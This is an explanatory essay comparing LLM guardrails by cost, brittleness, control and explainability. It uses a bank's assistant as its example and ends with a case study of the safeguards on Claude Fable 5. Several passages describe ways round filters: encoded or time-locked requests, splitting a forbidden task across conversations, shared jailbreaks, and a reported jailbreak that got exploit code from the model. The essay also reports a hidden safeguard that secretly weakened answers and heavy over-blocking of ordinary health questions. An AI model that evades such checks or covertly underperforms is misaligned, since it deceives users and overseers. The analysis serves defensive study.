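*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can reliably judge what an answer means. Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program shows a given behaviour. If a model can write programs, no filter can sort all of them correctly into harmful and harmless. The theorem assumes programs of unlimited length and a filter that never passes a harmful program or blocks a harmless one. A real filter can block any program it fails to analyse, though it will then block more harmless ones.

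They also consider reversible rewriting. Suppose the bank's secret interest rate is 5%, and the model adds some number to the digit before writing it. The answer "8" means 5 if the model added 3, and 7 if it added 1, so a filter can't determine from the "8" alone whether the answer reveals the rate. Good encryption can hide the content of whole texts from a filter in the same way.

This works only if the model rewrites the text accurately and the filter lacks the key. A filter that checks the whole conversation may find the key in the user's instructions. The bank could also block any answer that doesn't read as ordinary language, since few of its customers need such answers. This is harder for the makers of a coding assistant, whose users need strings that look random.

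The argument about harmless parts is harder to answer. Write A for the set of allowed answers and g for whatever the user does to combine several of them. The problem is that

y₁, y₂, …, yₙ can all be in A while g(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) is not.

A customer could ask the bank's assistant which of two funds charges less, which lost less in the last crash, and which suits people who may need their money soon. Each answer is permitted product information, but together they come close to a recommendation. A filter that checks each answer separately will pass them all. Checking the whole conversation helps unless the user spreads the questions over several conversations, as Anthropic's outside testers once did with a forbidden cybersecurity task. The bank could rule out the combination completely only by refusing to answer at least one of these questions for everybody.

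Trained refusals have the same weakness, since the model also processes only the part it is given. Encoded requests are different, because a model must in some sense interpret a request to carry it out.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that have less computing power than the model they guard. Its proof uses time-lock puzzles, which seal a message so that opening it takes a fixed number of steps, one after another, however many machines work on it. Suppose a puzzle takes a million steps, the model can run two million, and the filter can run 100,000. The model can open the puzzle and read the request inside, but the filter can't open it and can't tell a puzzle containing a harmful request from one containing a harmless request.

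Ball and colleagues prove that for some models there are harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. They also show that filtering the output is intractable in one setting. They conclude that filters outside the model can't be enough, and that safety has to involve the model's internals.

The proof assumes that certain problems in cryptography are hard, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. It shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that any chat model on sale can solve these puzzles, or how often a real filter would fail. It also doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model.

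The practical implication is close to Wei and colleagues' advice that a safety mechanism should be about as sophisticated as the model. Small encoders and blocklists are most exposed to this problem. The proof does not cover RLHF and activation probes, because they work inside the model, but this does not show that they succeed.

### What a higher cost buys

These arguments are all about guarantees, but an operator may be satisfied with less. Banks have long bought safes rated by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools. Such a safe is still worth having if a guard arrives within that time.

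Nasr and colleagues are right that a defence which falls to a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. But many attackers have neither the cluster nor the skill, and every failed attempt gives the operator a chance to notice them. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. The chance of succeeding before the account closes is then:

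0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

An attacker who can open 50 accounts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the accounts are independent. Opening that many is easy on many public chatbots but much harder at a bank that checks every customer's identity.

Making jailbreaks harder to find protects less once attackers share them. Seven hours of expert work is a lot for one person, but if it produces a universal jailbreak that ends up on a forum, everyone else can use it without that effort until the operator blocks it. How long a jailbreak keeps working therefore matters as much as how long it took to find. Attackers can also switch models. FAR.AI points out that a request one model refuses may succeed on another, so a developer who makes weapons advice harder to get from its own model may only be sending people to one where it is easier to get.

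For the bank's own rules, it is mostly harmless if an attacker gives up and looks elsewhere. Nobody will spend seven hours getting the bank's assistant to recommend gold when many websites already do. But someone who wants another customer's account details can't get them anywhere else, and might well spend seven hours trying.

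## Comparing cost, control and explainability

On most days nobody spends hours attacking the bank's assistant, but the bank still has to pay for its guardrails, change their rules and answer complaints about them.

The cost of a guardrail has four parts:

daily cost = building cost / days in use + running cost + maintenance + (wrong blocks × cost of each)

Missed requests do harm as well, but the bank's requirement of 90% recall already covers them.

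### Running a check a million times a day

Suppose the assistant gets 1,000,000 requests a day and a check handles them one at a time. The graphics processor (GPU) time is then:

GPU-hours per day = 1,000,000 × seconds per request / 3,600

Ahmed and colleagues measured 35.27 milliseconds per check for Reflex-Guard's encoder, or about 10 GPU-hours per million checks. They list Meta's guard model Llama Guard 2 at 255 milliseconds, or about 71 GPU-hours. These timings come from different set-ups, so the sevenfold gap is only a rough guide. Sai and colleagues timed three other guard models on a single H100, a much faster GPU than the T4 that ran the encoder.

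| Check | Time per request | Hardware | GPU-hours per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex-Guard's encoder | 35.27 ms | T4 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 255 ms | Other hardware | 70.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 110.56 ms | H100 | 30.7 |
| CoLaGuard | 342.0 ms | H100 | 95.0 |
| GuardReasoner | 4,407.8 ms | H100 | 1,224 |

Much of the difference between Llama Guard 2's and Llama Guard 3's times probably comes from the set-up, since both models have eight billion weights. Processing requests in batches also saves a lot of time. Liu and colleagues reduced GuardReasoner's time to 792 milliseconds per text, or 220 GPU-hours per million texts, by processing eight texts at once.

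A blocklist needs almost no computing power. Reflex-Guard's pattern matching takes under 0.1 milliseconds per request, which adds up to less than two minutes of processor time a day. A list with thousands of entries may take longer, but it won't need a GPU.

The bank also has to pay for idle hardware. A million requests a day is an average of 11.6 per second. If peak traffic is three times that, the embedding check needs at least two GPUs and the 255-millisecond guard model needs at least nine. Running them all day uses 48 and 216 GPU-hours, respectively.

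Neither amount of GPU time costs much. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), a study of how to divide spending between two kinds of fine-tuning, puts the rental price of an L40S, a mid-range GPU, at about $1.75 per hour. At that price, 9.8 GPU-hours cost $17 and 70.8 cost $124. Reini got similar figures for a general classification model with about two billion weights in *Decisions Are All You Need*, a blog post for the data company Snowflake. A million decisions would cost $24 if eight programs sent requests at once and $51 if only one did, because the GPU then spent more time waiting. The model got only 76% of the test questions right, so these figures indicate the price of running a small model but not how well it would work as a guardrail.

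Average times don't show occasional long waits. Ahmed and colleagues sent 100 prompts through their whole pipeline with logistic regression and found a median time of 41 milliseconds but a 99th percentile of 326. That percentile depends on one or two slow prompts, so the bank should measure its own response times.

Trained refusals add no separate check. Training changes the values of the model's weights but not their number, so processing each token takes the same amount of compute as before. A model trained to reason about a policy before answering uses more compute per response because it has to generate that reasoning.

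### What labels and training runs cost

Labels for an embedding check are cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, paid people $416 for 5,000 labels and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28. At those rates, labelling the 26,000 examples in Reflex-Guard's training set would cost about $2,200 with people or $28 with GPT-5.2. Judging whether an answer counts as investment advice may take longer than judging a short comment, but a bank could afford even ten times the price.

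RLHF needs comparisons, each of which requires an annotator to read a prompt and at least two answers. Published prices differ by a factor of 200. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models, reports $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, from fewer than 20 annotators working over about nine months. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 by dividing the cost of an earlier data collection by its number of samples. *The state of post training 2025*, from Interconnects, a newsletter on training language models, gives $5 to $20. At these prices, 10,000 comparisons could cost from $1,000 to $200,000. The difference between crowd workers and specialists probably explains some of that range.

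The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. The buyer can expect to throw out more of the early batches than of later ones, because the two sides are still working out the instructions.

A language model can make the comparisons for much less money than people can. Banerjee and colleagues generated conversations with one open model and had another choose the better answer, at about one cent per comparison for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. They then trained three open models on either human or model-made data and used another language model to judge the results. At every budget where they tried both, the model-made data did at least as well. Human data never beat the best model-made result on summaries. On helpfulness, it did so for two of the three models, but only with $13,000 worth of human data.

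Neither task involved refusing anything, so the bank can't assume that a model would apply its rule on investment advice equally well. Unchecked data can also be nearly useless. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the starting set brought almost no improvement, whereas adding curated ones kept helping. People verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, which an automatic process used to select the other curated ones. That seems a better use of human labels than pooling them with machine labels, which Banerjee and colleagues found generally did worse than using the better source alone.

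The computing for a training run can cost less than the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical RLHF run on a model with 70 billion weights that takes 125 hours on 64 GPUs and costs $9,600 at $1.20 per GPU-hour. For a model with eight billion weights, *Balancing the Budget* reports that fine-tuning on 10,000 examples takes about one GPU-hour, or $1.75. It puts human labels at $0.50 to $1.00 each, so labeling those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000.

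Labels may not cost more than computing for a laboratory as a whole. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that the industry spent 3.1 times as much on labelling in 2024 as on computing for leading models. But they compare the total revenue of labelling companies with the cost of the final training runs of six models, leaving out experiments. *A full accounting of models GPU use* reports that for Olmo 3, an open family of models, final training took only 17.8% of the GPU-hours spent on training and experiments together. If the same share held for the six models, including experiments would multiply the computing cost by 5.6, making it higher than the labelling cost.

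A bank that uses RLHF to train a model to refuse requests pays the full cost of that training. If it rents a model instead, it pays only a small part through the price of each request, because the laboratory spreads the cost over all its customers.

#### Keeping a guardrail up to date

Most of the maintenance cost is staff time. If someone paid $50 an hour spends two hours a week reviewing a blocklist's entries and complaints, that review costs about $14 a day, nearly as much as the embedding check's GPU time. An embedding check needs the same review, plus new examples when customers start asking about new topics. RLHF has an additional cost because a developer that moves to a new model family can't simply reuse its old comparisons, which work best on answers from a closely related model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

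### What wrong blocks cost

If one wrongly blocked customer in ten phones the bank and each call costs $5, a wrong block costs $0.50 on average. If one request in a thousand is disallowed, the bank's limit of one wrong block per thousand allowed questions permits 999 wrong blocks a day, which would cost about $500. That is about four times the guard model's daily computing cost of $124 and 29 times the embedding check's $17.

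Ahmed and colleagues report a false positive rate of 5.4% for logistic regression, although their precision figure implies a rate closer to 7%. At 5.4%, the bank would wrongly block about 54,000 requests a day at a cost of $27,000.

The guard model costs $107 a day more to run than the embedding check. It would recover that difference by avoiding 214 wrong blocks a day, which requires a false positive rate only 0.02 percentage points lower. The bank should therefore choose mainly on error rates, and compare GPU costs only between checks that make equally few mistakes. The answer might be different for a free chatbot whose users don't mind rephrasing after a refusal.

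### Changing one rule by tonight

Suppose a regulator questions how the bank sells its gold fund. At noon, the bank decides that from tonight the assistant must discuss the fund only with staff. The times below are estimates unless a source is named.

For any filter outside the model, the bank's own software can skip the new rule for anyone logged in to a staff account.

Adding the fund's full name, abbreviation and ticker symbol to a blocklist takes minutes, and deleting the entries undoes the change exactly. The entries will miss "that gold thing you sell". They will also block customers who already own the fund and want to know how to complain about it. If the list also scans answers, it will block the fixed reply "I can't discuss the gold fund" unless that reply bypasses the scan.

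An embedding check needs examples, perhaps 50 questions about the fund and 50 that the check must let through, about gold cards, storage fees and other funds. Scoring those and 10,000 ordinary questions to choose a threshold would take about six minutes at Reflex-Guard's speed, so most of the afternoon would go on writing the examples and reading the mistakes. If the fund gets its own examples and threshold, the change can add blocks but can't remove any, whereas retraining one classifier that covers every topic could change the verdict on any text. The bank can restore the earlier behaviour exactly in both cases if it kept the old version.

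If the guard model takes a written policy, the bank adds a sentence about the fund and another about staff. Writing them takes minutes, but the model processes the whole policy at once, so the new sentences may affect its verdicts under the old ones. The bank should rerun all its tests before tonight. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026) describes testing a guardrail on a local machine against large public datasets of risky prompts. No public dataset will contain questions about this bank's gold fund, so the bank has to add its own questions. Restoring the old text undoes the change. A guard model with fixed categories would need new labels and training instead.

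Changing the model's trained behaviour takes longest. Annotators would compare answers about the fund, with some prompts marked as coming from staff so that the model could learn the exception. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives six weeks as a typical delivery period for such data, and the 125-hour training run in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* would add five days. Sai and colleagues say, as background and without measuring it, that alignment training is costly to update after deployment. This is clearly true when people compare the answers and the model is large. But a bank running its own model with eight billion weights could use another model to generate the comparisons in an afternoon, train for an hour and finish the same day.

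The bank would then have no time to check what else the training had changed. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat even on harmless dialogue summaries weakened its refusals. The bank can undo the training by reloading the old weights, but that also removes everything else the model has learned since. If the training is stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights kept separate from the rest, the bank can detach it without losing the other changes.

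The bank would probably add an instruction to the system prompt rather than change the model's weights. The instruction takes minutes to write or remove, and it also covers follow-up questions that never name the fund. It relies on the developer having already trained the model to follow such instructions. It makes the right answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the model may also stop answering questions about gold cards.

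#### When the bank rents the model

A bank that uses a laboratory's model through an API can make all these changes itself except the training. Some laboratories let customers fine-tune models, but the laboratory chooses the models and sets the terms. It is unlikely to retrain its main model to fix one bank's problem with one fund. It may also replace that model on its own schedule, and the bank then has to repeat its tests.

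When the bank rents a model, its filters can only remove answers. Loosening them won't help if the laboratory has trained the model to refuse questions about money laundering that the bank's fraud team needs answered. The bank can try explaining the purpose of the questions in the system prompt, ask the laboratory for different access or rent another model.

### Explaining a block to the customer

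Suppose a customer asks, "Can I buy gold coins at your branch?", gets a refusal and complains.

If the blocklist stopped the question, the log shows that the question matched the entry "buy gold". Anyone can confirm that this entry is the cause by removing it and sending the question again. The log doesn't show why somebody added the entry. Similarly, people who worked out that ChatGPT was blocking a handful of names still couldn't tell how each name got onto the list.

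A nearest-neighbour check can show a reviewer the stored examples closest to the question. If "Should I buy gold coins as an investment?" is at the top, the mention of coins probably triggered the check. These examples determined the verdict, but the check may be less accurate than other classifiers. In Ahmed and colleagues' comparison, it had the lowest recall of the seven classifiers. Part of that gap comes from using the same threshold for all of them, since the nearest-neighbour check also blocked fewer harmless prompts. Its lower AUC suggests that it would still be somewhat worse with a better threshold.

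Logistic regression allows an exact explanation that hardly anyone can use. In the earlier example with weights (4, 8) and a constant of −6, the text at (0.6, 0.8) got a score of 2.8 before conversion to a probability:

4 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 − 6 = 2.4 + 6.4 − 6 = 2.8

Most of the score came from the second number in the embedding, but that number has no meaning a reviewer could name, and a real embedding has hundreds of such numbers. Removing one sentence at a time and scoring the rest is more useful. If the score falls below the threshold without the sentence about coins, the reviewer at least knows which sentence mattered. The bank can also store labelled examples and show the closest ones, but these only illustrate the verdict, because logistic regression doesn't compare new text with stored examples.

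#### Whether a model's stated reason is the real one

If the model itself refused, it may have added, "I can't help because buying gold coins is an investment decision." This explanation is the easiest to read but also the hardest to trust, because the model generates it like any other text. Annotators reward reasons that sound right, and nothing in standard RLHF checks those reasons against the computation that led to the refusal.

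When a filter outside the model caused the block, the model can only guess at the reason, as ChatGPT did about David Mayer's name.

When Sai and colleagues ran the guard model CoLaGuard without its six hidden reasoning steps, its average F1 score fell only from 83.78 to 80.92. In a simpler version of the design, the model's internal states for harmful and harmless texts were already separate at the first step and moved little further apart afterwards. The reasoning steps evidently help with some texts, but the model can judge most texts without them. A guard model that writes out its reasons might likewise settle many verdicts first and produce the reasons afterwards. These experiments give grounds to suspect this but don't prove it, because they don't test written reasons directly.

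Removing the written reasoning doesn't solve the problem either, because even an unreliable explanation gives a reviewer something to check. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that biases may be harder to detect in a model with hidden reasoning than in one that writes its reasoning out.

The bank can test a stated reason by changing only the fact it mentions. If the assistant says it refused because the user isn't a member of staff, a tester can send the same question 20 times with a note in the system prompt saying the user is staff, and 20 times without it. If the model refuses 18 times without the note and 17 times with it, being staff made little difference and the stated reason was probably wrong. If it refuses only twice with the note, the reason was probably right. The tester needs repeated trials because the model's answers vary by chance. This test is too slow to run for every complaint,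 but it is practical for a reason that keeps coming up.

### Appeals and evasion

A customer who can see a rule can argue that it shouldn't have applied, but someone who wants to get around the rule can also see what to avoid. How much each of these matters depends on the rule.

The bank loses little by announcing that the assistant won't discuss the gold fund. Someone who evades that rule only gets a description they could find elsewhere, and the announcement lets honest customers know to phone instead. The bank should also publish the rule that protects other customers' account details, but keep the patterns that enforce it in a log for staff and auditors. Secrecy only slows attackers down, since they can still learn from what gets blocked, but it barely affects honest customers because few of them have a good reason to see the patterns.

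An appeal also needs somebody who can correct the mistake. With a blocklist, the bank can delete or narrow the entry, which immediately helps everyone who sends a similar question. With an embedding check, it can add the wrongly blocked question to the allowed examples, then test whether the question gets through. A trained refusal has no single entry or example to correct. The bank can try a new instruction, and the developer can save the complaint for the next round of training.

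A developer can publish the written policy it trains a model to follow. This gives users a standard to appeal to, and it helps evaders less than publishing a blocklist would, because the policy doesn't show where the model fails to follow it.

### The guardrails against the four criteria

In this table, cells marked "measured" are based on a test or a timing, and cells marked "argued" are based on reasoning about how the mechanism works. The figures come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the guardrails within a column.

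| Guardrail | Cost | Brittleness | Control | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Under two minutes of processor time per million requests. Measured on Reflex-Guard's few patterns. | Slater's fixed patterns stopped 15.4% of plainly harmful requests. Measured. | Minutes to add or delete an entry. Argued. | The matched entry is the cause. Argued. |
| Embedding check | About 10 GPU-hours per million requests. Measured by Ahmed and colleagues. | Five added on-topic terms cut one classifier's refusals of off-topic questions to between 51% and 70%. Measured by Rzepka and colleagues. | An afternoon, because new examples need a tested threshold. Argued. | Nearest examples are readable, but that method caught 86.0% of harmful prompts against 94.7% for logistic regression. Measured. |
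| Guard model | 31 to 1,224 GPU-hours per million requests on an H100. Measured by Sai and colleagues. | X-Teaming succeeded 92% of the time against Llama 3 behind GuardReasoner. Measured by Wang and colleagues. | Minutes to edit a written policy, then hours of tests. Argued. | Written reasons are readable but may not match the cause. Argued. |
| Activation probe | About 1/21,000 of the arithmetic of a guard model with four billion weights. Argued, from a calculation. | Google's preferred probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. Measured. | New examples, new training and access to the model's activations. Argued. | Shows which tokens scored highest but not why. Argued. |
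| RLHF | No separate check to run. Argued. About $500,000 for a smaller labelling contract, a reported price. | Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time once five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied. Measured by Qi and colleagues. | Weeks with human comparisons, and only whoever controls the weights can do it. Argued. | The stated reason may not be the cause. Argued. |

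## Combining the guardrails in one deployment

No guardrail is best on every criterion, so most operators need several. They first need to decide which guardrail to use for each rule, because using all of them for every rule mostly adds mistaken blocks.

### Matching each rule to the cheapest guardrail that can express it

A guardrail can implement a rule if its input contains enough information to distinguish violations from permitted text. A blocklist is enough for the bank's rule on its code name, because any answer containing "Project Kestrel" breaks that rule. Whether an answer gives investment advice depends on its meaning, so the bank needs an embedding check for that rule, with a guard model for questions about investing that may only concern fees.

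Checking text can't enforce every rule. For example, a filter can't determine from the answer alone whose balance "£2,310" is. The database should therefore return only the logged-in customer's records, so that the model never receives anyone else's.

Rules about how to answer, such as declining politely and offering a phone number, belong in the system prompt. Whether a request breaks the rule "Don't help fraudsters" depends on the user's intent, so the bank has to replace that rule with one it can test, such as never describing how staff verify callers.

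### Running cheap checks first

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a stronger check only on what the cheap one flags. Its cost is:

cost per request = cost of cheap check + share passed on × cost of stronger check

At the speeds given earlier, an embedding check takes 9.8 GPU-hours per million requests and a guard model takes 70.8. If the embedding check sends 5% of requests to the guard model, the two together take 9.8 + 0.05 × 70.8 = 13.3 GPU-hours.

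The cascade also changes the error rates. If the system blocks only what both checks flag, then:

recall = R₁ × R₂ and false positive rate = F₁ × F₂

R₁ and F₁ are the embedding check's recall and false positive rate, and R₂ and F₂ are the guard model's rates on the requests it receives. Suppose the embedding check has a low threshold and flags 98% of requests for investment advice and 5% of other questions. The guard model confirms 97% of the flagged requests for advice and wrongly confirms 1% of the other flagged questions. The cascade has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, which meets both parts of the bank's requirement.

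The bank has to measure the guard model on flagged requests, because those are the hard ones. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of harmless security questions. If the guard model wrongly confirmed harmless flagged requests at the same rate, the cascade would wrongly block 0.7% of all harmless questions, seven times the bank's limit.

The embedding check lets through 2% of requests for advice. These never reach the guard model, so nothing later in the cascade can catch them, which is why the threshold is low. Text that the embedding check handles badly, such as an encoded passage or an unexpected language, should go to the guard model whatever its score.

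### What three checks block and miss together

An operator can instead let any one check block a request. Suppose a blocklist misses 70% of attacks, an embedding check misses 10% and a guard model misses 5%, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, the totals are:

harmless requests blocked = 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

attacks missed by all three = 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.35%

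The errors may also fall on the same texts.

| How the errors fall | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.97% | 0.35% |
| On the same texts as far as possible | 1% | 5% |

The guard model catches 95% of attacks whatever the other two guardrails do, so the combination can miss at most 5%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the difference is between three or four successes and 50.

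The worst outcome occurs when the checks miss the same attacks but wrongly block different harmless requests. The operator then blocks about 3% of harmless requests and still misses 5% of attacks. The guard model alone would have missed the same 5% of attacks and blocked only 1% of harmless requests. Before keeping a check, an operator should therefore count how many attacks and how many harmless requests only that check blocks.

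### Why shared training data makes failures coincide

Two checks trained on the same examples find the same attacks familiar and the same attacks strange. Suppose 90% of attacks resemble the training data and 10% don't. Each of two checks misses 2% of the familiar attacks and 80% of the strange ones, so each misses 9.8% overall:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.098

If their failures were independent, both would miss 0.098², or about 1%. But even if the checks err independently within each type of attack, both miss 6.4%:

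0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.80² = 0.064

Nearly all of those attacks are strange. Guard models such as GuardReasoner, CoLaGuard and RealGuard, which were trained on the same collection of data, are therefore unlikely to fail independently. Checks can also fail together if they started from the same language model or if one model labelled all their training examples. An adaptive attacker makes shared failures more common by searching for an input that gets past every check.

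Checks that use different information are more likely to fail on different attacks, as Anthropic's activation probe and guard model did. A blocklist on answers can catch a code name even if the user asked for it in a language the input check can't handle. A tester can measure how much the checks' failures overlap by running new attacks through every check, even after one has blocked them, and counting the attacks that all of them miss.

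### Refusing, falling back or asking a person

Refusal is right when any answer would cause harm, as with a request for another customer's account details. Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes both. The system sends requests to build software exploits to an older model that is less capable of helping, and blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. A weaker model wouldn't help the bank with investment advice, because the bank isn't licensed to give such advice, whatever its quality. The bank instead uses a fixed reply with an adviser's phone number.

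Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that resending a blocked request to the same model usually fails, because the offending text is still in the conversation. The software should instead retry on the weaker model and keep using it for the rest of the conversation. Developers using Anthropic's API also have to turn on fallback for every request, including those sent by retry buttons and helper agents. Otherwise, the user gets only a refusal when a request is blocked.

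Human review costs far more. At a million requests a day, a check that just met the bank's requirement would flag about 1,900. If each took two minutes to review, the work would keep more than eight people busy all day, and customers would have to wait for their answers. It is usually better to have people review appeals and a sample of blocks afterwards, and to hold a request for review only when the customer can wait and a mistake would be serious, such as a change to a payment limit.

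### Logging decisions and retesting

For every request, the log should contain the version of each check, the score or matching entry, the action taken and the model that answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators of Claude Fable 5 found that Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch of model in a separate log event, not in the answer. Anyone who didn't search the logs would have credited one model with another's work.

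The whole system needs retesting after any change to a blocklist entry, a threshold, the encoder, the written policy, the system prompt or the model, because a change to one check alters what the next one receives. If the embedding check starts sending 10% of requests to the guard model instead of 5%, the guard model's workload doubles and its error rate on the new mix of requests is unknown. The test set should include every mistake that staff have confirmed, so that the tests can detect it if a later change brings it back.

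### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for vetted organisations. The company worried that the model could make cyberattacks much easier and help with biological weapons, so it combined trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis of misuse. It also required all users' traffic to be kept for 30 days so that staff could investigate new attacks.

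The classifiers check every request for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. At launch, when a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the checks also cover files, web pages and saved memory, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. The same was true of ChatGPT's blocked names, but the consequence here is much milder.

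#### A deliberately wide margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more harmful requests near the boundary. It also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, which may unlock only harmless content inside the margin.

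The biology filter was even less precise. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Users complained immediately. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said that terms central to routine defensive work often triggered the fallback. The clearest evidence comes from Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*. Between 9 and 12 June, they entered 500 questions from a public collection of health searches, each in a new conversation. The system sent 243 (48.6%) to the fallback model before any answer appeared and cut off another 21 mid-answer.

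Fallback was most common for cancer questions (32 of 36) and rare for questions about diagnosis or treatment (1 of 55). The system rerouted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but answered the same question about high blood pressure. This looks like a filter reacting to vocabulary, although the researchers note that their design can't separate wording from subject. They also didn't record whether Opus 4.8 then gave a good answer, so 48.6% is not a refusal rate.

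The same study shows how wrong blocks add up. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the 500 questions, but only 25 of these were among the 243 that Fable 5 rerouted. A system that blocked every question that either one declined or rerouted would have blocked 313 questions, or 63%.

#### Under 5% of sessions and 0.05% of queries

Two much lower rates circulated in June, and they measure different things. Anthropic's figure of under 5% is the share of sessions in which the visible classifiers fired at least once. The 0.05% figure, from Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026), is the share of tasks affected by a separate, hidden limit on help with AI development. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) puts that share at 0.03% of traffic. Goldman's figure is probably the right one, since Noqta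 names Fortune, which published her article, as its source. Cunningham and colleagues also reported 0.05%, but for weapons classifiers on an older model.

The unit matters as well as the filter. If each query independently has a chance q of triggering a filter, the chance that a session of n queries triggers it at least once is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.05% and 100 queries, that is 4.9%. So even one filter could produce both figures if sessions were long.

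The practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US wrongly called the 5% a false positive rate, since it includes correct blocks. It is also an average over all subjects. Adiniaev and colleagues' result is compatible with the 5% as long as sessions like theirs, with a single health question, made up no more than about a tenth of all sessions. Doctors and security staff could therefore learn very little about their own work from a low average.

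#### Hidden safeguards

The limit on AI development worked differently from the other safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's system card, which said that the model would not fall back and that users would not see the intervention. Instead, the system would deliberately weaken the answer, for example by changing the prompt or adding steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's activations to shift its behaviour.

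Researchers protested within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make these safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would get a reason.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make it robust enough, while a hidden one can be narrower and was quicker to release. That is a real advantage, but a hidden safeguard also prevents honest users from appealing and makes every poor answer suspect, including those the filter never touched. For a product people pay to rely on, these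 harms clearly outweigh that advantage.

#### Nineteen days offline

The suspension happened because the US government had come to believe that the safeguards were too weak. It was unrelated to users' complaints that they were too strict. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order arrived on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

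The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It objected to recalling a product over such a narrow jailbreak. This account is mostly Anthropic's own, and the company had an interest in playing down the finding. According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

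The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so the controls lasted 18 days and the outage 19. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) gives the same count. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier, after the government approved their access on 26 June.

#### Changes after the return

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier and said it blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the fix for one narrow technique inconvenienced many users who had never tried it.

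The biology filter took longer to improve. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, it announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Everyday health questions should now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. If the reduction applied evenly to Adiniaev and colleagues' questions, about 7% would still go to the weaker model, but nobody appears to have repeated their audit.

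Anthropic again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, because the model was better at cybersecurity. The company reports that the guardrails produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than Opus 5's.

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before any output. By September, it was charging for them in biology, distillation and AI development, to make coordinated attacks more expensive. It chose the subjects where its false positive rates were lowest, which limits the unfairness, but users whose requests are wrongly blocked in those subjects still pay.

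### A small bank on a rented model

Unlike Anthropic, a small bank that rents its model can't retrain the provider's classifiers or choose a weaker model to fall back on. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the provider's safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate. Those safeguards also don't cover code names or investment advice, so the bank has to enforce its own rules on both.

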